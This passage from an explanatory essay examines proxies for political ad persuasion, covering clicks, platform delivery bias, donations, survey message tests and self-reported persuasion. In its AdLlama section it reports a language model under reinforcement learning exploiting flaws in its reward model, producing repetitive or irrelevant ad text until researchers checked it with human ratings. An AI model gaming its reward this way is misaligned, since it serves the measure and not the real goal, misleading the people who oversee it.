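*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named the paradox and showed that it can occur even with proxies that satisfy the formal criteria statisticians had proposed until then. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proved in 2013 that it requires at least one of three conditions. The treatment may have an opposite effect that bypasses the proxy, as when the ad annoys people who don't click. Something else may influence both the proxy and the outcome. Or the treatment may fail to raise the proxy for some of the people whose outcomes depend on it.

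That last fault can mislead a campaign that looks only at averages. Suppose support for the candidate is 40% among people who skip an ad at once, 50% among those who watch 15 seconds, and 51% among those who watch all 30 seconds, and that watching causes these differences. Everyone watches 15 seconds of the current ad. With a new ad, 40% skip at once and 60% watch to the end. Average watch time rises to 18 seconds, but support falls from 50% to 46.6%. An index that predicted each person's support separately would correctly show this drop.

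In the best-known medical example, doctors hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) enrolled patients in whom a drug could suppress these beats, then randomly gave them the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, which were the proxy, but more than doubled the death rate, and the researchers didn't know why.

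*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. With superscript 1 for the treatment and 0 for the control, they are:

- People with higher values of the proxy tend to have better outcomes: P(Y > y | S = s) increases with s in both groups.
- The treatment makes it at least as likely that a person exceeds any given level of the proxy: P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s.
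- At each level of the proxy, treated people do at least as well as untreated people: P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s).

The annoying ad meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because people who saw it and didn't click support the candidate less. The campaign can check the second condition with its own click data. To check the third, it needs to know how people who saw the new ad voted, and it uses clicks because it doesn't have that information.

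### When a less faithful proxy is the better choice

A campaign might conclude that it should always use the proxy whose true effects follow votes most closely. Tripuraneni and colleagues, who work at Google, show why this can be a mistake. An operator never sees a proxy's true effect, only an estimate with noise in it, so they measure a proxy's quality by the correlation between its estimated effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

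quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal).

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, "signal" is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments, and "noise" is the variance of the error in a single experiment. Noise is inversely proportional to the number of people tested, while r stays the same, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

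Take a survey question about the candidate with r = 0.9 and clicks with r = 0.5. Suppose that ads' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point on the survey and 0.5 points on clicks, that about half of people support the candidate, and that about 1% click. These numbers are invented, but they give the following qualities:

| People in each group | Survey | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
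| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Clicks are the better guide in tests with fewer than about 1,100 people per group, because survey answers vary so much from person to person that small-test results are mostly due to chance. In larger tests, surveys are much better, because more data can't raise the quality of clicks above 0.5.

Survey answers also cost far more than clicks, so a campaign rarely chooses between groups of equal size. With these numbers, a campaign that can afford 1,000 survey answers per group does better with 100,000 click records. If it can afford about 2,200 answers per group, even an unlimited number of clicks would do no better.

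Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same pattern in 307 experiments on a recommendation system, most with at least a million users. When one metric moved, it usually agreed with the long-term outcome, but it showed a statistically significant effect in only 6% of tests. Another agreed less well but was significant in 37%, and it had the higher quality, 0.26 against 0.17. A weighted combination reached 0.30 by giving more weight, in larger experiments, to metrics that agreed better with the long-term outcome.

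Even a proxy with a quality of 0.30 is a weak signal for a single decision. If true effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, it points in the right direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. An operator that makes thousands of small decisions can still benefit from those odds, but they are little help to a campaign choosing one ad for its last two weeks.

The formula also treats each new experiment as a random draw from the same population as the past ones, which Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Sigerson and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail. A platform might find that changes that bring users back after 7 days also bring them back after 60, and then start sending a notification every 7 days. The short-term number goes up, but the platform can't use the past experiments to predict what happens at 60 days, because none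 of them raised the short-term number that way.

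## Clicks, shares, sign-ups and donations

Clicks, shares, sign-ups and donations are quick and inexpensive to record, but the platform that records most of them also uses them to choose who sees the ad next. A click count therefore depends on both the ad and the audience the platform chose, and an optimizer that learns from the count can't separate their effects.

### How a platform turns an objective into an audience

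A campaign that advertises on Facebook first chooses an objective from a menu. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) describes two that political advertisers probably use often. Under "Reach", Facebook aims to show the ad to as many people as possible, and under "Traffic", it aims to show it to the people most likely to click. The menu has no option for votes, because Facebook can't observe them.

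The campaign also sets a budget and describes the people it wants to reach. The platform then repeats the same steps each time one of those people is about to see an ad:

1. For every ad competing for that person's attention, a model predicts how likely the person is to do what the advertiser asked for.
2. An auction combines the prediction with the advertiser's bid and picks a winner.
3. The person sees the winning ad, and the platform records whether they click, donate or scroll past.
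4. The record goes into the data behind later predictions.

In a simplified auction, an ad's value is the bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose a candidate bids $1 per click, and the model predicts a 3% chance that a supporter clicks and a 1% chance that an undecided voter does. The ad is worth 3 cents in the auction to reach the supporter and 1 cent in the auction to reach the undecided voter. A shoe ad worth 2 cents loses the first auction and wins the second. To reach the undecided voter, the candidate would have to bid more than $2 per click. Most of the campaign's money will go to reaching supporters, even though nobody at the campaign decided to leave out undecided voters.

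### Why comparing two ads also compares two audiences

Ali and colleagues tested this with political ads in 2019. Facebook told advertisers where the people who saw an ad were located, but not their party. The researchers therefore targeted registered Democrats in one half of North Carolina's media markets and registered Republicans in the other half, so that a person's location revealed their party. They repeated the test with the halves swapped. An ad for Bernie Sanders, an ad for Donald Trump and a neutral ad about voting ran at the same time, with the same audiences, budgets and "Traffic" objective. Democrats made up about 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad, 47% of those who saw the neutral ad and 39% of those who saw the Trump ad.

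Users' reactions could have skewed delivery this way, if Democrats clicked on the Sanders ad and the platform then showed it to more Democrats. To rule that out, the researchers made three ads that looked identical to users and led to the same voter registration site. Facebook's software, which inspects the page behind each link, received Trump's website for one ad, Sanders's for another and a neutral page for the third. Delivery was still skewed, and in one conservative audience the ad that Facebook connected with Sanders cost about 1.5 times as much per person reached as the one it connected with Trump. So the platform had used each ad's content to help predict who would find it relevant, before anyone reacted.

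The price difference was larger for ads that openly promoted the candidates. After a week, reaching a thousand people in a liberal audience had cost $21 for the Sanders ad and over $40 for the Trump ad. The researchers ran these ads themselves on small budgets, and the skew didn't appear when they targeted lists of past donors. Facebook has changed its system since 2019. But the experiments show that an ad can reach a partisan audience even when the campaign targets a balanced one.

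Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain what this does to tests of ads. A platform's A/B test randomly decides which ad each person is eligible to see. The delivery algorithm then chooses which of the eligible people actually see it, and it chooses differently for each ad. Researchers call this divergent delivery. It can reverse the result of a test, as in this invented example with two ads for the same candidate:

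| | Attack on opponent | Plan for local hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who saw it | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Clicks from supporters | 320 (4%) | 150 (5%) |
| Undecided voters who saw it | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Clicks from undecided voters | 20 (1%) | 105 (1.5%) |
| Overall click rate | 3.4% | 2.55% |

The hospital ad had a higher click rate among both supporters and undecided voters, but the attack ad had a higher overall rate because the platform showed it mostly to supporters, who click more. If both ads had been shown to equal numbers of supporters and undecided voters, the hospital ad's rate would have been 3.25% and the attack ad's 2.5%. The campaign can't correct for this because the platform doesn't report which voters were undecided. An optimizer would spend more of the budget on the attack ad, which would then reach even more supporters.

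Braun and Schwartz found divergent delivery in a test of recruitment ads they ran on Facebook with the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads about a domestic violence unit and 47.4% of the audience for ads about patrol officers, although both sets of ads were targeted at the same people. The gap is small, but gender is one of the few characteristics Facebook reports. The audiences could have differed more in interests or past behavior, which the algorithm uses but advertisers can't see.

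*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) made the first large-scale measurement of how audiences differ within an A/B test. The researchers, several of whom work for Meta, examined 181,890 tests that advertisers had run. They compared the audiences within each test on demographics, activity and the 72 numbers with which Meta's ad system summarizes a user. If the audiences had been alike, about 5% of the comparisons would have been statistically significant by chance, but 25% were. The difference was larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap, in 22% of the comparisons. Some of these differences arose because advertisers had given the two ads different budgets or target audiences. In tests that matched on those settings, 14% of the differences still passed the threshold when the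 objective was a purchase or similar action, compared with 5% when it was awareness.

Burtch and colleagues consider it useful that these tests mix the effect of an ad with the effect of targeting. An advertiser that wants sales learns how well each ad will sell under the algorithm's usual delivery, and doesn't need to know whether the text or the audience made the difference. This reasoning fails for a campaign that wants votes, because the algorithm delivers ads to the people it predicts will click. The test can then identify which combination of ad and audience gets more clicks, but the campaign wants to know which message changes more votes. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook* (2025), a review of studies that used such tests, found that researchers had limited awareness of this mixing.

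Meta also offers lift tests, which compare people who are eligible to see an ad with a random holdout group from whom the platform withholds it. Both groups go through the same delivery process, and Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance in 3,204 of these tests. A lift test therefore gives a sound estimate of an ad's effect on the people the algorithm chose for it. But as Braun and Schwartz point out, a difference between two ads' lifts may reflect their audiences rather than the ads themselves, because the algorithm chose different people for each.

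An advertiser can reduce divergent delivery by giving all the ads the same "Reach" objective, budget, schedule and placement, and limiting each person to about one view. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of how comments under a social media post affect behavior, used equal budgets, simultaneous launches and a similar limit on views. Burtch and colleagues found no meaningful imbalance in tests with the strictest settings, but only three of the 181,890 tests had them, and a search of two more years found 17. It is unclear whether this approach works for political ads, because Ali and colleagues also used "Reach" and a limit on repeat views in their week-long experiment, and the partisan difference in price persisted.

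### AdLlama, a model trained on clicks

Platforms can use click records to write ads as well as to deliver them. AdLlama, a language model in Meta's ad-buying tool, suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, describe how they trained it and how it affected click rates.

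They started with a reward model. Meta already had a tool that let advertisers submit several human-written texts for one ad, with the same image and targeting. From its records, the researchers took English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times and formed about 7 million pairs. In each pair, they labeled the text with the higher click rate as the better one. The reward model gives a score r to each text, and training adjusts the scores to fit the labels, using the formula

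P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A text has a 50% chance of beating a rival with the same score and a 73% chance of beating one that scores a point lower. The team also trained a model to predict click rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

The reward model picked the better text in about 57% of pairs it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its errors were unavoidable because the labels contain noise. If one text has a true click rate of 3.3% and another 3.1%, and Facebook shows each 2,000 times, the worse text will get more clicks about 36% of the time. Many texts had far more views, so their labels are more reliable.

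Two texts with the same targeting may still reach different audiences, and more views can't remove this second source of error. The tool was designed to find the most engaging version while the ad was running. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in click rates within a pair to the text, since everything else about the ad was the same, but the reward model may have learned partly which texts the platform shows to people who click a lot.

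The second stage used reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. The algorithm tried to maximize the average of

r − β × KL − α × length.

KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, and length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text. The constants β and α set the size of the two penalties. The team added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long texts.

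The scores rose reliably, but after a certain amount of training the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy past the point where it helps the real goal. The language model was learning to exploit flaws in the reward model. To choose a version from before the decline, the team checked the texts using a small number of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data.

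Meta then ran a 10-week test in early 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers, randomly giving each one either AdLlama or an older model trained to imitate selected ads. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and they created about 640,000 ad variations in total. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3% versus 3.1%, p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

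Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, though no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that advertisers liked the suggestions. But Meta's system can choose among an ad's variations when it delivers the ad, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the larger selection, even if the average text was no better.

The AdLlama test measured clicks, views, ads and variations, but not purchases or persuasion, and its business categories don't include politics. Jiang and colleagues write that they used the click rate as a proxy for the purchase rate because purchases are too rare. The test is strong evidence that a company can get more clicks by training a language model on past clicks, but it can't show what those clicks were worth to the advertisers.

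### Whether clicks follow purchases or opinions

The most direct evidence on purchases comes from *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, in which Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues studied 58 campaigns from 2011. The campaigns were for well-known brands, such as airlines, banks and shoe companies. For each campaign, an advertising firm showed banner ads to randomly chosen web users, typically for several months. It recorded who clicked, who visited the brand's website and who bought something within seven days.

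The researchers then trained three models per campaign, one each to predict clicks, site visits and purchases, and tested how well each could identify buyers. The measure was the chance that a model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer, which is 0.5 for random ranking. Models trained on clicks averaged 0.49 and models trained on purchases 0.53. The researchers also counted the buyers among the 20% of users each model ranked highest. Compared with a random 20% of users, this group included 9% fewer buyers for the click models, 21% more for the purchase models and 61% more for the site-visit models.

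Models trained on site visits predicted purchases better than models trained on purchases because visits, though a less faithful signal, were much more common. In almost half of the campaigns, fewer than one ad view in a million led to a purchase, so the purchase models had very little data to learn from. In the few campaigns with hundreds of purchases, training on site visits had no clear advantage.

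In 42 of the 58 campaigns, nobody who clicked bought anything. Dalessandro and colleagues suggest that a few people produce most clicks, that some clicks are fraudulent, and that years of rewarding clicks had led designers to make ads that attract the wrong people. Most of them worked for the firm, which sold ad targeting and so had an interest in showing that better targeting was possible. The data also predate most mobile advertising. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who click resemble people who buy.

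The 58 experiments tested which signal identifies future buyers, many of whom might have bought without seeing an ad, so they don't show that a campaign should score its ads by visits to the candidate's website. A model trained on those visits would probably be good at finding the candidate's supporters, which would help recruit volunteers but not win new votes. Dalessandro and colleagues argue that site visits should also help predict the extra purchases an ad causes, but they published no results for people who hadn't seen an ad.

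The evidence on political opinion is thinner. Coffman's *Putting Metrics to the Test*, a report from the testing company Swayable, describes an experiment it ran with Harmony Labs, a nonprofit that studies media influence. The two organizations promoted 18 videos on progressive issues on Facebook and recorded clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. Separately, Swayable surveyed 10,000 people who had watched either one of the videos or an unrelated public service announcement. The difference in agreement between the groups, which measured how much each video changed opinion, did not correlate with engagement.

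Coffman's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* describes two videos about DACA, a program that protects some undocumented immigrants from deportation. "Heartache", which showed crying children separated from their parents, was among the most engaging videos on the subject. Among the most conservative viewers, those who watched it supported DACA less than the control group did. A sarcastic video that drew far less engagement raised support even among these viewers. An optimizer rewarded for shares would have promoted "Heartache", which could have reduced support for DACA if the video's audience grew beyond people who already agreed.

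This test is weak evidence that engagement and persuasion are unrelated, too weak to support Swayable's conclusion that engagement isn't "a viable proxy." With 18 independent videos, even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.47. The survey results were also noisy, which could hide a real relationship. If each video had its own control group and all the groups were the same size, each group had about 280 people, and the estimated effect on a yes-or-no question would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Swayable published no correlation coefficient on either page, and it sells the kind of survey test that a campaign would need if engagement were useless.

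The political scientist Alexander Coppock says in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) that ads provoke very different emotional reactions, but that these don't correlate with how well the ads change minds. In the Florida experiment by Coppock and colleagues, people watched the videos to the end more than 100,000 times. Many campaigns would report that as a success, but the estimated effect on the vote was close to zero.

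Another weakness of shares is that they may come from people who can't vote in the race, as with the AI videos around Spencer Pratt's campaign. Rahmanan describes campaigns that make dozens of versions of an ad and test which gets the most engagement, and notes that an outrageous version may get national news coverage. An optimizer that counts shares would favor such an ad even if few of the people sharing it lived in the district.

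### Donations and sign-ups

Donations are a good signal for fundraising because they are what the campaign wants. An optimizer succeeds at fundraising if it raises more money than its ads cost, even if every donor is already a loyal supporter.

The donations credited to an ad can include money that would have arrived anyway. Donations didn't fall detectably when Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's feeds. Yello's *An ad blocker for political ads* reports that the researchers took this to mean that people who donate don't do so through donation ads. If someone clicked on an ad and donated, a platform would credit the ad even if that person would otherwise have given the same amount through the campaign's website a week later. A campaign can measure how much extra money its appeals raise by withholding them from a random part of its list.

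New money is worth some votes because the campaign can spend it on persuasion. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimated that television yields six votes per $1,000, and at that rate a $25 donation would buy about 0.15 votes. Counting donations this way is defensible in a score meant to reflect votes, but it would be a mistake to treat a donation as a sign that the ad had won over the donor.

In *No Better Than Soup*, Barrett and McGregor (2025) distinguish persuasion from instrumental goals, which are fundraising and building an email list, and develop survey measures of instrumental effects. In an online experiment, people saw a fundraising, list-building or persuasion ad from the 2020 Biden or Trump campaign, or an ad for a can of soup. Statistical analysis of the answers found that the instrumental and persuasive measures were related but distinct, which is a reason not to use one in place of the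 other. But none of the political ads did better than the soup ad on either kind of measure, so the experiment can't show whether ads that raise more money persuade fewer people.

The stronger reason for caution is that donations come mostly from people who already support the candidate. Allcott and colleagues found that Facebook users mainly saw donation ads from their own party, while the ads they saw from the other party were most often meant to persuade. About 20% of the political ad views in their Facebook comparison group came from "lookalike" targeting, in which the platform searches for people who resemble those on a list, such as a campaign's donors.

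An optimizer that uses donations to measure persuasion will make this imbalance worse. Suppose it first splits its budget equally between supporters and undecided voters, and supporters give ten times as much. It then shifts money toward supporters and collects more data on which appeals work on them. After a few rounds, it has nearly stopped showing ads to undecided voters, so it has too little recent data to detect which ads would win them over.

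Sign-ups have the same problem, but a campaign can check them more easily. Allcott and colleagues found that 17% of the presidential ads sought information about users, such as contact details. A new email address is valuable mainly because its owner may donate or volunteer, and the campaign can see within a few months who did. If an ad offering a free sticker brings in 5,000 addresses and $500, and a petition brings in 1,000 addresses and $4,000, the campaign can learn to prefer the petition. But if it treats sign-ups as evidence of changed votes, it has no similar way to correct its mistakes.

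### How the signals lose information

These signals can also get worse when a technology company changes what it records. For example, campaign software counts an email as opened when the recipient's device downloads a tiny invisible image from it. In September 2021, Apple introduced a privacy feature in its Mail app that downloads such images automatically, whether or not the person reads the email. For people who turn the feature on, a recorded open is almost no evidence that they read the email.

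Suppose a campaign tests two subject lines with true open rates of 20% and 24%, and half of the list uses Apple's feature. If every email to that half counts as opened, the recorded rates are 60% and 62%. Both subject lines appear far more successful, but the difference between them has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 2. To detect that smaller difference with the usual 80% power, the campaign needs about 9,300 people per group instead of 1,700. It may also conclude that iPhone owners are its keenest readers and send them more email. This is a form of drift, a growing gap between a proxy and the outcome it stands for, and a software update can cause it even if voters' behavior doesn't change.

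Donations became harder to trace in April 2021, when Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refuse. If someone sees an ad in the Facebook app and later donates on the campaign's website, Facebook may be unable to connect the two, in which case it won't count the donation as a result of the ad. Ads that appeal to iPhone owners will then look less effective than they are, and an optimizer may cut them. Platforms use statistical models to estimate some of the missing donations, so the results advertisers see include estimates as well as recorded donations.

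Platforms have also removed ways of choosing an audience. *Advertising Online Surveys on Social Media* describes three studies that recruited people through Meta's ads. The first two used political and demographic targeting, but Meta withdrew the political option before the third. A campaign that loses a targeting option can't directly compare its new results with its old ones, because the same ad now goes to a different mix of people. Ali and colleagues warned that advertisers who target broader audiences may give the platform's algorithm even more control over who sees their ads.

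The largest loss came in the European Union. Google and Meta had stopped accepting political ads there by October 2025, when new EU rules on the transparency and targeting of political advertising took effect, objecting that the rules were unworkable. European parties can still post on these platforms for free and count likes and shares. But they can no longer buy equal delivery for two political messages or use the platforms' tools to withhold an ad from a random group. A model trained on their earlier ads gets no new data of the same kind, so the click rates it predicts reflect voters and issues from before the ban.

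## Randomized surveys of opinion change

A campaign can avoid the platforms' delivery algorithms by testing its ads in a survey. A testing company randomly assigns people to see different ads and then asks how they plan to vote. The random assignment lets the campaign compare the ads fairly.

These tests have become routine. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the testing company Swayable worked in 6 of the 30 toss-up House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 in 2022. In 2025, Swayable tested ads for the great majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts, according to *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, a post by Packer on the company's website.

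A stated voting intention is closer to a vote than a click is. But the people in these tests watch an ad because the survey requires it, and they answer within minutes, though the election may be months away.

### How a message test works

A typical test has five steps:

1. The campaign uploads its ads and says which voters it cares about, such as adults in Michigan.
2. The company recruits people online and asks about their age, party and other characteristics.
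3. Software randomly assigns each person to one of the ads or to a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving.
4. After the video, everyone answers the same questions. One asks how likely they are to vote for the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 10.
5. An analyst converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracts the placebo group's average from the average for each ad.

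If the placebo group averages 48.0 and the people who saw ad 7 average 49.2, ad 7 has an effect of 1.2 points. That could mean that 1.2% of people switched sides, or that 12% moved up one step on the 0–10 scale. Hewitt and colleagues got similar results when they instead counted everyone above the midpoint as a supporter.

Most people's answers depend far more on their party than on any ad, so analysts adjust for what people said in step 2. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 40 points, and party and other characteristics explain three quarters of the variance. The adjustment reduces the standard deviation to 20 points, so the test needs a quarter as many people.

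### What 617 campaign ads did

Hewitt and colleagues analyzed every experiment that campaigns ran on Swayable during the 2018 and 2020 elections to test video ads for or against a candidate. The archive covers 146 experiments, 617 ads, 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. Campaigns could not choose which results the researchers used, so the data include failed ads as well as successful ones. All the ads supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, but academics from outside the company analyzed the data.

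The table gives effects in percentage points. "Downballot" contests are those below the presidency, such as races for the House and Senate.

| Contests | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects | Range covering about two thirds of ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 3.8 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

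The 2018 average is the least certain. Some of those surveys let people answer "no opinion", and people in the placebo group did so more often, probably because they hadn't heard of the candidate. Leaving those answers out may have shifted all the effects in a survey up or down together, though it shouldn't have changed the differences between ads much.

The second column of numbers comes from a meta-analysis, because simply comparing the ads' scores would mix chance variation with real differences. The archive has roughly 650 people per group. With a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment, each ad's estimated effect would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, twice the true spread among 2020's downballot ads. The meta-analysis subtracts the variance that chance would produce from the variance in the estimates. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, for example,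 the standard deviation of the true effects would be √(1.2² − 1.1²), or about 0.5 points. This shows how much ads differ in general, even when no one can be sure which of two ads is better.

### Why testing can be worth a tenth of the budget

Hewitt and colleagues expect ads to have much smaller effects in the field, where people see them in a different format and have time to forget them. For their simulations of a Senate campaign, they therefore based the average effect on an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per vote. From the surveys they took only the ratio of the effects' standard deviation to their average, about 0.51. An ad one standard deviation above average would then win about 50% more votes than an average ad for the same money.

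In the simulations, campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million won the most votes by spending 10–13% of the budget on making and testing extra ads. When ads hardly differed, the best amount to spend was zero. Larger campaigns gained more because they could afford bigger tests and had more airtime in which to apply the results.

Noisy tests can still win a campaign more votes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a campaign tests five ads like those in the 2020 downballot races, with 650 people per ad, and runs the one that scores highest. The test will often miss the best ad, but on average the chosen ad will be about 26% more effective than a random one. If testing takes 12% of the budget, the campaign wins 0.88 × 1.26, or about 1.11, times as many votes as it would by spending the whole budget on an untested ad.

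The calculation assumes that every ad loses the same proportion of its effect between the survey and the election. If some ads lose much more than others, the ad that does best in the survey may not win the most votes. Hewitt and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this assumption, because doing so would require measuring the effects of many different ads in the field. Measuring the effect of even one ad was barely possible in the experiments described earlier.

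### What works in one election may not work in the next

A campaign could save money if it could learn general rules from past tests. To look for such rules, research assistants coded the 617 ads for features that academics or consultants thought important. These included whether an ad was negative, who delivered the message, whether it gave new facts and whether it tried to make viewers angry or enthusiastic.

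Ad features that went with larger effects in the 2018 downballot races did not do so in 2020. In 39 comparisons across types of election, Hewitt and colleagues found only one consistent, statistically significant relationship, which was that "pushier" ads did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both the 2020 downballot and presidential races. The pattern didn't hold for vote choice, and the coders often disagreed about how pushy an ad was. Depending on the contest, the main features together explained between none and about a third of the variation in effects on vote choice.

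One likely reason is that voters compare each ad with everything else they have heard. An ad about a candidate's experience may work well in a year when her opponent is attacking her as a novice, and do nothing two years later. The ads also differed in many ways besides the coded features, so these comparisons can't show what would happen if a campaign made one ad angrier. A language model trained on the same tests might find patterns that no one thought to code, but those patterns would be useful only if they lasted from one election to the next, which the patterns people had proposed did not.

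Results seem to hold up better within a single campaign. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 presidential ads in 59 experiments between March and November 2016, with 34,000 people in total. They tested some ads in several weeks and found no significant change in how well they worked. Hewitt and colleagues also reanalyzed other researchers' tests of policy ads, which had been run twice, six months apart. The ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second.

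The 2016 ads moved vote choice by 0.7 points on average, with a standard error of 0.7, so the result isn't statistically significant. The average is close to the 0.8 points that Hewitt and colleagues found for the 2020 presidential race. The estimated spread in effects among the 2016 ads was 2 points, but it was so imprecise that the data were also compatible with no differences.

The two papers share an author, Alexander Coppock, but give campaigns different advice. The 2016 paper finds that effects vary little from ad to ad or person to person, so it advises campaigns to think carefully before paying to tailor ads. The Swayable paper recommends spending heavily to find the best ad. Both can be right, because a difference of half a point is small compared with everything else that affects a vote but large compared with the effect of the average ad. The comparison with the average ad is the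 relevant one for a campaign that has already decided to spend $1 million on airtime.

### Why asking people what persuaded them doesn't work

Showing everyone the ad and asking whether it changed their minds would be cheaper than a randomized survey, but people may answer by stating their opinion instead of how it changed. Researchers call this response substitution. Pollsters often ask this kind of question about news events. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a poll asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, and 29% said more likely. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) suggests that these voters meant they supported him anyway.

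Graham and Coppock compared people's own accounts of how information changed their opinions with the results of randomized experiments. In one case, people read about Tony Cornish, a Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of making inappropriate sexual comments. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, however, the accusation had almost no effect on Democrats' support and lowered Republicans' support by 2 points on a 7-point scale.

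Across 10 pieces of information and two parties, the self-reports gave the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of 20 cases. Some of the experimental effects were close to zero, so their direction was partly luck, but random guessing would have been wrong in only about 10 cases. Graham and Coppock reduced the number of wrong directions to 3 by asking people for their current opinion and then what it would be if they had not known the information. A later list of corrections, *Errata*, does not change either count.

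The problem is just as severe for major news. After a New York jury convicted Donald Trump in May 2024, over 60% of people who had supported him earlier in the year told YouGov that the verdict made them more likely to vote for him. But their voting intentions, which YouGov had also recorded before the verdict, hardly changed. Answers to hypothetical questions asked before the verdict were wrong in the other direction, suggesting that a conviction would lower his support among his supporters by about 10 points.

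A chatbot that asked voters after each conversation whether it had changed their minds would collect thousands of answers. Its best scores would come from people who already liked the candidate, so an optimizer trained on those scores would target more of these people.

Ratings of how persuasive a message is have a similar weakness. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which wasn't significantly better than chance. Defenders of ratings point out that people who rate a message highly also tend to follow its advice. But as with clicks, this correlation across people doesn't tell a campaign which of two messages to choose. For example, someone who already wants to quit smoking may give every anti-smoking ad a high rating and then quit.

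*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors early in the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that people rated several public health messages as significantly more persuasive than a standard one. Three studies then tested how four messages affected people's intentions to follow health guidelines, and none of the four consistently did better than the standard message.

People who work in politics aren't much better than the public at guessing which messages persuade. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, measured the effects of 172 written messages about 21 political issues, such as legalizing marijuana and canceling student debt. The messages came from sources including voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages or none, then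 asked for their opinions. They also asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

Political practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade. The public overestimated the messages' effects, but after correcting for this, the researchers found no meaningful difference between the groups. Experience and expertise in an issue didn't improve predictions either, although 91% of the practitioners had been directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

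Expertise may improve predictions more in other fields. *Politicizing mask-wearing* asked 1,034 people to predict how seven messages would affect attitudes and behavior on masks. Academics and behavioral science practitioners predicted more accurately than laypeople, but all the groups overestimated the effects. For political messages, the larger test by Broockman and colleagues is the better guide, and it implies that an optimizer scored by a consultant's judgment is learning from something close to noise.

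### From a survey answer to a vote

A message test measures an ad's effect on people who watched it, but most people on a phone scroll past. In the Florida experiment on gun control ads, about one in ten recorded views lasted to the end.

The ad that does best in a survey test can gain fewer votes in a social media feed, where many people don't finish it. Suppose ad 3 persuades 1.5% of the people who finish it and ad 9 persuades 1%, so ad 3 does better in the survey. In a feed, 8% of people finish ad 3 and 20% finish ad 9, which has a livelier opening. If an ad only affects people who finish it, then for every 1,000 people reached, ad 3 gains 1.2 votes and ad 9 gains 2. A campaign could multiply each survey effect by the ad's completion rate, but the people who finish an ad in their feed may already agree with it.

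#### How quickly effects fade

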